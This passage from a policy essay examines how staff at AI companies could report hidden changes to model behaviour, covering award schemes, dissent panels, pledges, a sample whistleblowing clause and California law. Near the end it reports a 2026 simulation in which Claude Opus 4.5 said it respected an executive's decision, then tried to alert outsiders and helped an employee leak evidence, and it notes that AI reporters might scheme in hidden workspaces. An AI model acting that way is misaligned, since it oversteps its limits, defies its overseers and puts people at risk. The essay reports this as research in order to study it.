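| Ethics & Compliance Initiative, United States, 2020 | 79 per cent, up from 44 per cent in 2017 | Employees judged for themselves what counted as retaliation; such a large rise in three years may partly reflect the survey or the pandemic |
| Brown and colleagues, Australia, 2008 | 22 per cent treated badly by managers or colleagues | Old, and limited to government; people driven out of their jobs could not answer |
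| Dyck, Morse and Zingales, United States, 1996–2004 | 82 per cent fired, pushed out or given different duties | Only famous frauds and named employees |

The Australian figure is probably the better guide for someone who raises an ordinary concern at work, and the figure from Dyck et al. for someone who publicly accuses senior executives of fraud. An engineer who asks where users can read about an adapter is much closer to the first situation. None of these surveys measured the risk at AI companies, where employees may hold much of their wealth in shares that the employer controls.

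### Choosing a design for hidden model changes

Near-miss reporting suits cases where a model has drifted from its spec by accident. Two examples are the bugs that made Claude's answers worse for weeks in 2025 and the update that xAI said had revived old instructions to Grok. Other developers could have the same fault, and a detailed anonymous account might help them find it, as a warning from another airline might have saved TWA 514. An engineer who loaded an adapter for the wrong customers would also admit it more readily if promised no punishment.

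Two features of aviation would be hard to copy, though. NASA can hide a pilot among thousands of others, but only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so an account of an unusual routing fault might identify the company and even the team. AI engineers also have no licence for a regulator to suspend, so any promise of immunity would have to come mainly from their employers. This design would be harmful if someone had deliberately hidden the change, because NASA doesn't investigate the reporter's account and destroys the original, which an investigator would want to keep.

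Awards are better suited to deliberate concealment, because the people who know about it often have the most to lose. Daniel Kokotajlo put about $2 million at risk when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. According to its 2025 figures, the SEC gave awards to about 15 per cent of the people whose claims it decided. At that rate, and with an award of 20 per cent of the money collected, the SEC would have to collect about $67 million for the expected award to equal a $2 million loss (2 ÷ (0.15 × 0.20)). A good tip probably has a better chance than 15 per cent, because many rejected claims had little connection to the case, but most tips never lead to a case.

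The larger obstacle is that somebody must first fine the company. The SEC can do so if a hidden change deceived investors. The FTC, the more natural authority for deceived customers, generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so the penalty for a single violation could not meet an SEC-style threshold, which requires more than $1 million. The EU's AI Office can impose far larger fines on developers of general-purpose models, but EU law gives whistleblowers no share of them.

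Badly designed awards could also encourage people to wait while a deception spreads and the likely fine grows. To prevent this, the SEC can reduce awards for people who delay reporting. A similar rule for AI would need to be strict, because the company can remove the evidence within minutes.

A dissent process is most useful when people agree on what the software does but disagree about what the spec means. Before the launch of Fable 5, for example, Anthropic staff could have used one to argue over whether the constitution's honesty standard covered the hidden safeguard. Such a dispute would be similar to Peck's over the Diablo Canyon licence, and an investigator looking for misconduct would have little to add.

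OpenAI's review of safety concerns resembles such a process, but it has no deadline or appeal. The NRC's older rules also gave the dissenter some say over who sat on the panel. That matters at a company where the executive who approved a feature may choose its reviewers. Even so, the NRC decided Peck's case itself, and a company would judge its own promise to customers. The company could also call a plain deception a difference of interpretation and send it to a panel, so a dissent shouldn't replace a misconduct report.

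## Rules and pledges that would close the gaps

Awards, near-miss reports and dissent panels work best when the hidden change breaks a rule. Few rules apply to most chatbot changes, because specs describe the model rather than the company's duties, and most whistleblower laws cover only reports of illegality or serious danger. A company could write the missing rule within weeks. A law would take longer, but it would bind companies that don't adopt such a rule voluntarily.

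### A pledge and a spec for the whole system

Forethought suggests that AI companies pledge not to use undisclosed, conditionally applied inference-time interventions "to degrade or alter answers". A company could still restrict any subject if it disclosed the restriction.

The pledge's wording leaves two gaps. First, it covers only inference-time changes, so a company could secretly train a model to be worse at a subject without breaking the pledge. Second, a company might argue that an instruction in every user's system prompt isn't conditional. xAI could have said this about the February 2025 prompt that told Grok to ignore certain criticism of Elon Musk, although the prompt affected only some answers. A drafter can close the second gap by defining a change as conditional if it affects only some answers, even if the software applies it everywhere.

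Forethought also wants these disclosures to be prominent but doesn't propose wording. A workable rule would require the disclosure wherever the company makes a claim to which the intervention is an exception. If a launch post lists the subjects that trigger safeguards, it has to list all of them. The company could test prominence by showing the post to 100 customers and asking whether the product ever weakens an answer without telling them. If most of them don't realize that it does, the disclosure isn't prominent.

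Forethought's second proposal, the system spec, comes in two versions. In the simpler one, the company declares that its existing spec applies with equal weight to the model and to every deployment of it. This takes one sentence and would settle whether "model" includes the filters. But much of a spec is advice on weighing values, which is of little use for a router, and the developer can't be fully responsible for prompts that other businesses write.

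The other version is a separate document describing how the whole system behaves. It would be more informative but harder to keep accurate, because engineers constantly change the serving software. A short public register of conditional interventions would give users most of the benefit. An entry for Fable 5 after Anthropic's reversal might read: "Flagged requests about frontier AI development go to Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. This has applied since June 2026."

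Forethought accepts that these promises would give only weak protection, about as much as model specs do, and thinks outside verification should follow. Until then, employees are the main check on whether a company keeps its promises.

### Reporting on the spec

Chan starts from a different problem, that the public can't tell whether developers follow their existing specs. He proposes that system cards include a test for every behaviour in the spec, or explain why there isn't one, and that developers keep publishing results after release. For each significant violation, the developer would describe the violation and its severity, how it investigated, what it fixed, and whether it changed its processes.

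A hidden conditional intervention would barely change an average score. If a model follows its spec in 98 per cent of answers, and an intervention then spoils the answers to 0.03 per cent of requests, the score falls to about 97.97 per cent. Chan himself doubts that outsiders could interpret even the difference between 95 and 98 per cent. The incident reports would be more useful, because an engineer who finds a strange adapter could use them to check whether the company already knows about it.

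Chan also suggests that a safety framework name an employee responsible for following the spec, and state whether or when staff can blow the whistle on egregious violations. The engineer could then ask that employee on the first day. But the employee needs direct access to the board, or the executive who approved the adapter could overrule them. "Egregious" is also a high bar. A secret loyalty to the chief executive would meet it, but softened criticism of a water company might not.

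### What companies have adopted

As of early December 2026, no major developer appears to have adopted Forethought's pledge or a full system spec, though several have adopted parts of these proposals.

OpenAI's promise about objectivity comes closest to the pledge, but it covers only system messages, not steering vectors, adapters or routing. After the Fable 5 reversal, Anthropic told users, "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This is a good principle, but Anthropic applied it to one product and did not promise never to hide a safeguard again.

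Signatories of the EU's code of practice must already give the AI Office something like part of a system spec. According to GovAI, the description they submit must include the system prompt, the model's principles, how it should prioritize different instructions and the topics it should refuse. None of these would necessarily reveal a steering vector or a router, and the public doesn't automatically see the description.

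OpenAI has partly adopted Chan's idea of reporting on adherence. In March 2026 it released a set of tests designed to cover as many statements in its Model Spec as possible with a small number of examples, and it published how well successive models complied with each section. With so few examples, the tests are unlikely to trigger a change that affects only a narrow range of prompts.

Microsoft's safety framework is a useful model for staff reporting because it includes the right to report. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Microsoft's promise that employees can raise concerns about the framework "with protection from retaliation and the option for anonymity". However, the framework covers dangerous capabilities, not everyday honesty. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Anthropic and Google DeepMind said that their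 policies cover gaps between public claims and internal practice. OpenAI did not, although it makes some of the most specific promises in the industry in its spec.

### A specimen clause

The following clause combines Forethought's pledge with Chan's suggestion about staff, but sets a lower threshold than "egregious". A company could put it in its whistleblowing policy and publish it next to its spec. It assumes the company has independent directors, and a lawyer would need to adapt it to each country.

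> If you are a current or former employee, contractor or outside evaluator, you may report information that gives you reasonable grounds to suspect that one of our products departs significantly from a specific statement in our published spec, or that we use or plan to use an undisclosed intervention. An intervention is a change outside the model's training that alters answers for some requests or users. You don't have to show that it is illegal, dangerous or deliberate. We have disclosed an intervention only if we tell users each time it acts, or if our launch announcement and main help page state which subject or group it affects and what it does to the answers. You may report to the employee responsible for the spec, to Compliance or to an independent director, and nobody whose conduct is in question may handle your report. You may also report to a public authority at any time, without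 telling us. Within two working days we will acknowledge your report and preserve the relevant records. Within 30 days, or before release if that is sooner, we will tell you in writing whether we will remove the intervention, disclose it or leave it as it is, and why. If lives or an imminent election are at risk, we will decide within two working days. If we miss a deadline, your report goes to the independent directors. We may keep a safeguard's triggers, thresholds and methods secret. We may withhold its subject only if naming it would help someone cause serious harm, and only with an independent director's written approval, which expires after 90 days. These secrecy rules limit what we must publish, not what you may report. We ask you to describe the effect and leave weights, code and user conversations for the investigator to obtain. We will not punish you for a report made on reasonable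 grounds, even if you are mistaken, or for promptly reporting your own honest error. No other agreement with us overrides this protection.

These deadlines are shorter than the EU's, which allow seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give feedback. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report* recommends the EU periods as a model for California, but the records of a hidden change need protection sooner.

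The clause doesn't protect disclosures to journalists. AIWI would allow staff to go public when they suspect imminent harm or when other channels have failed, as EU law does. A bolder company could add this to the clause.

Publishing the clause would also give it some legal weight in the United States. A company that broke a specific promise to customers about hidden interventions might be deceiving them, and employees could then report it as a suspected violation of law. The company should repeat the sixth paragraph in its employment contracts, since staff may not be able to enforce a policy that isn't in their contracts.

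Staff also need to know that the clause exists. AIWI suggests that companies prove their training works, for example by showing that 90 per cent of a random sample of employees can correctly answer 80 per cent of non-trivial questions about reporting.

### Fable 5, a bug and an abuse filter

The clause would have covered the original Fable 5 safeguard before launch. The safeguard altered answers to certain requests without notifying users, and Anthropic left it out of the launch post, so the paragraph in the system card would not have counted as disclosure. The words "or plan to use" would have protected the people who tested the prototypes, and Anthropic would have had to answer them before 9 June.

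Anthropic could have complied by announcing in the launch post and on the main help page that Fable 5 sometimes weakens answers about frontier AI development without telling the user, while keeping the classifier's triggers secret. But an employee could still have reported the conflict with the constitution's rule against passing off watered-down work, because the clause applies the spec to products, not only to models. Anthropic would then have had to choose whether to explain in writing why the rule didn't apply, change the rule or make the safeguard visible.

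The clause is harder to apply to the bugs that made Claude's answers worse for weeks in 2025, because the engineer who first notices worse answers can't know whether a bug or a policy caused them. The clause still protects that engineer because it requires reasonable suspicion, not proof of intent. Once the investigator finds a bug, the company can fix it and close the report without accusing anyone. The engineer who caused the bug also has some protection, like a pilot who reports an honest mistake to NASA.

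Suppose a company runs a filter against people who try to create sexual images of children. The filter refuses some requests openly and returns a blurred image for others without explanation, so that offenders don't learn how to rephrase. If the company says publicly that it blocks or degrades such requests without always telling the user, the filter is disclosed, and Compliance can close a report about its secrecy in a day. An employee who tells a regulator that the filter exists has harmed nobody, and the clause asks employees to leave out how it works.

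The director's approval is for rarer cases, such as a safeguard against one unpublished route to a pathogen. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, discussed below, gives a reason to keep this exception narrow. It argues from experience in computer security that "security through obscurity" won't work for AI, although it supports withholding details of specific vulnerabilities until somebody can fix them.

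### The dispute over broken company policies

A company can refuse to adopt any of these measures, and most of the public pressure to adopt them comes after a scandal. Legislators therefore have to decide whether the law should protect employees who report that a company has broken its own policies.

A working group appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom noted in a draft report on AI policy in early 2025 that some conduct may pose a clear risk and violate company policies without breaking any law. The group suggested that lawmakers consider broader whistleblower protection. Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold objected in comments that LawAI published but that do not represent its views.

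Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, thought readers could take the draft to mean that dangerous conduct should count only if it also broke a company policy. Such a law would discourage companies from adopting strong policies, since staff at a company without them would have nothing to report. They asked the group to drop or qualify that wording and preferred the test in the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which protects government employees who reasonably believe they are reporting "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

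*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the group's final version from June, keeps the phrase and adds the example of releasing a model without following the company's own safety protocol. It doesn't recommend making a policy violation a condition of protection, but it doesn't rule this out.

In the same month, Wilson and colleagues proposed a wider rule. Their ideal law would protect reports of illegal conduct, significant risk to public welfare, or a breach of the company's public commitments. They argue that because the United States has few laws specific to AI, employees need to be able to hold companies to statements made on a website or at a conference.

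Whether the wording uses "and" or "or" determines which hidden changes an employee can safely report. The table leaves out reports of suspected illegality, which all three approaches would protect.

| Hidden change | Danger and a broken policy | Danger alone | Danger or a broken promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weapons filter is off while the safety framework describes it as on | Protected | Protected | Protected |
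| Medical answers become dangerous, and the company has promised nothing about them | Not protected | Protected | Protected |
| Answers soften criticism of a water company, despite a promise of candour, and nobody is in danger | Not protected | Not protected | Protected |
| Fable 5's original safeguard | Not protected | Probably not protected | Probably protected, if the constitution counts as a public commitment |
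| Answers favour one party, and the company never promised neutrality | Not protected | Probably not protected | Probably not protected |

Requiring both danger and a broken policy is the worst choice, for the reason Bullock and Arnold give. Under a test of danger alone, a company loses nothing by publishing a precise spec. But that test would leave most reports of hidden changes unprotected, because few such changes threaten anyone's health or safety.

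The rule proposed by Wilson and colleagues would make model specs much more useful to employees. Bullock and Arnold's objection applies less strongly to this rule, since a company with no spec would still face reports of danger, but some of the problem remains because every precise promise would give staff one more thing to report. A drafter who chooses this rule should name model specs explicitly, because Wilson and colleagues explain it mainly in terms of AI safety commitments, and a company might deny that a promise of political neutrality is one.

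None of the three covers the political tilt in the last row. A better solution is to regulate the concealment itself. The law could require large developers to disclose prominently any intervention that alters answers for only some requests or users, and forbid materially false statements about how their products behave. SB 53 already bans false statements about catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower statute would then protect an employee who reported an undisclosed tilt, whether or not the company had published a spec, because the employee would be reporting a violation of law.

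Such a law would need careful exceptions, because users' own settings, rules for children and week-long tests of tone also change answers for only some people. It could exempt users' own settings and short tests on random samples, and let companies file sensitive safeguards confidentially with the Attorney General. A company might also argue that the law compels speech. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, American courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure rule if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the duty isn't too burdensome. A duty to disclose that a product sends certain questions to a weaker model should meet that test, though a duty to explain why an answer is biased might not.

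The law also needs somebody competent to receive reports. Bullock and Arnold recommend a government hotline or office with procedures for handling sensitive information and passing it to people who can act. One insider told AIWI that they wouldn't contact a regulator without knowing the right person or agency. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, examined whistleblowers from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. They conclude that a programme will work better if it pays rewards, protects people from retaliation, accepts anonymous reports, has enough staff and money, and advises people who are still deciding. Thirty cases can't show how much each feature contributes. Advice seems especially valuable for AI employees, since an engineer may not know whether a hidden adapter is illegal, dangerous or merely embarrassing.

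LawAI adds that the law should cover contractors and outside evaluators, and should state that no agreement can waive its protection.

### Vaguer specs, leaks and trivial reports

Chan concedes that pressure to demonstrate adherence could lead developers to write vaguer specs or leave out behaviour they expect to get wrong. The specimen clause makes this worse in one respect, because it protects reports about "specific" statements and so gives companies a reason to avoid making them. Its second ground for reporting reduces this problem, since employees can report an undisclosed intervention whatever the spec says.

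Companies also have their own reasons to be precise. OpenAI uses its spec to coordinate research, product, policy and legal staff, and argues that a clear public target helps people tell bugs from intended behaviour. Customers may demand precision too. Chan cites an American executive order that requires models bought by the federal government to be truthful and open about ideological judgements, and agencies can ask sellers what they have done that affects accuracy. A company that replaced its promises with "we strive for balance" might find those questions harder to answer. These incentives are weaker for a company that sells mainly to consumers.

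Protecting whistleblowers poses a real but manageable risk to trade secrets. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would let a company obtain a rival's weights by hiring one of the rival's employees, and could help hostile groups copy dangerous capabilities. Wilson and colleagues would therefore protect disclosures of trade secrets only when made to lawyers, regulators, Congress and similar bodies. They found few cases in which a whistleblower harmed a company by revealing its secrets, and in those cases the secret was part of the wrongdoing. At Theranos, for example, insiders revealed that the company's blood-testing technology didn't work.

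Federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets applies only to reports of suspected violations of law, so it may not cover an engineer who reports a dangerous but legal change. Wilson and colleagues propose extending the immunity to reports of significant risks to public welfare.

Wider protection could also produce more trivial reports. AIWI replies that the EU opened company channels to suppliers, shareholders and others without an overwhelming number of reports, and cites a 2021 survey by EQS in which companies were satisfied with the results. EQS sells whistleblowing software, so this isn't neutral evidence. In any case, a first check takes little time. A company that received 200 reports a year and spent three hours sorting each one would need 600 hours, about a third of one employee's working year. A few people can still flood a channel, as two did when they sent the SEC thousands of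 tips, so the company needs to be able to close repeated reports together.

### Secret government orders

A government might order a company to change its model's answers and forbid it to tell anyone. In June 2026 the US government ordered an AI company to restrict access to one of its models, which the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* describes as a first. Although that order was public and concerned access rather than answers, it shows that a government is willing to intervene directly in a released model.

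No pledge or company policy can override a lawful secrecy order, and an employee who reveals classified information may go to prison. But a company can promise to challenge such an order in court, and to withdraw a feature openly if it can't offer it honestly. Apple did something similar in February 2025, when it publicly withdrew its strongest encryption option from British users after press reports that the British government had secretly demanded access to encrypted backups.

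OpenAI promises further transparency when it significantly adapts model behaviour because of local laws, but its rule that localisation must not override the more important parts of the spec has an exception for legal compliance. A company could make a stronger pledge by also promising to tell users when their answers are restricted, unless the law specifically forbids telling them.

Only legislators can solve the employee's side of the problem. They could name recipients for reports who have security clearance, such as an inspector general or a legislature's intelligence committee, and protect staff who tell those recipients that an order appears unlawful or exceeds what the government authorised. This would not help in a country where the legislature supports the deception.

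### AI systems as reporters

AI now does much of the work at these companies, so an AI system may be the first to find a hidden adapter. *AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes giving AI systems deployed inside AI companies reporting channels and training in how to use them. In its example, an AI agent improving a training pipeline discovers that an outside account can access unreleased models. It traces the change to its own user and reports the evidence without telling that person. *AIs as Whistleblowers* also argues that as AI takes over more of the research, human staff may lose the detailed knowledge they need to notice such problems.

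It also lists serious drawbacks. AI systems might send so many false reports that nobody notices the true ones. The systems might need workspaces hidden from the people they work for, which a misaligned system could use to scheme. A company could also sabotage the channel.

A simulation in July 2026 showed what an AI system might do without an approved outside channel. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) includes it among several alignment failures. According to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026), the researchers placed Claude Opus 4.5 in a fictional Anthropic safety team and told it to "do the right thing, even when it's hard". Claude found conflicting safety results for a new model and emailed a fictional version of Dario Amodei, the chief executive, who decided to proceed. Claude replied that it respected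 the decision, but then tried to alert outside researchers. When that failed, it helped a junior employee leak the evidence.

Maury Shenk, who runs the alignment company Ordinary Wisdom, warned that researchers can design such scenarios to produce a particular outcome, and that Anthropic has an incentive to present AI as dangerous. Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, was more worried about accountability, because nobody had told Claude to leak anything or coach the employee. In a real company, she could have lost her job over a decision an AI system had largely prepared for her.

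The simulation is a good argument against letting AI systems choose outside recipients for their reports, but a weaker one against an internal channel with human reviewers. Even in an internal channel, an AI system's report should count only as a tip for a person to check. The company controls the system's training, prompts and permissions, so if it can secretly alter a chatbot's answers to the public, it can also alter what its own AI systems report.
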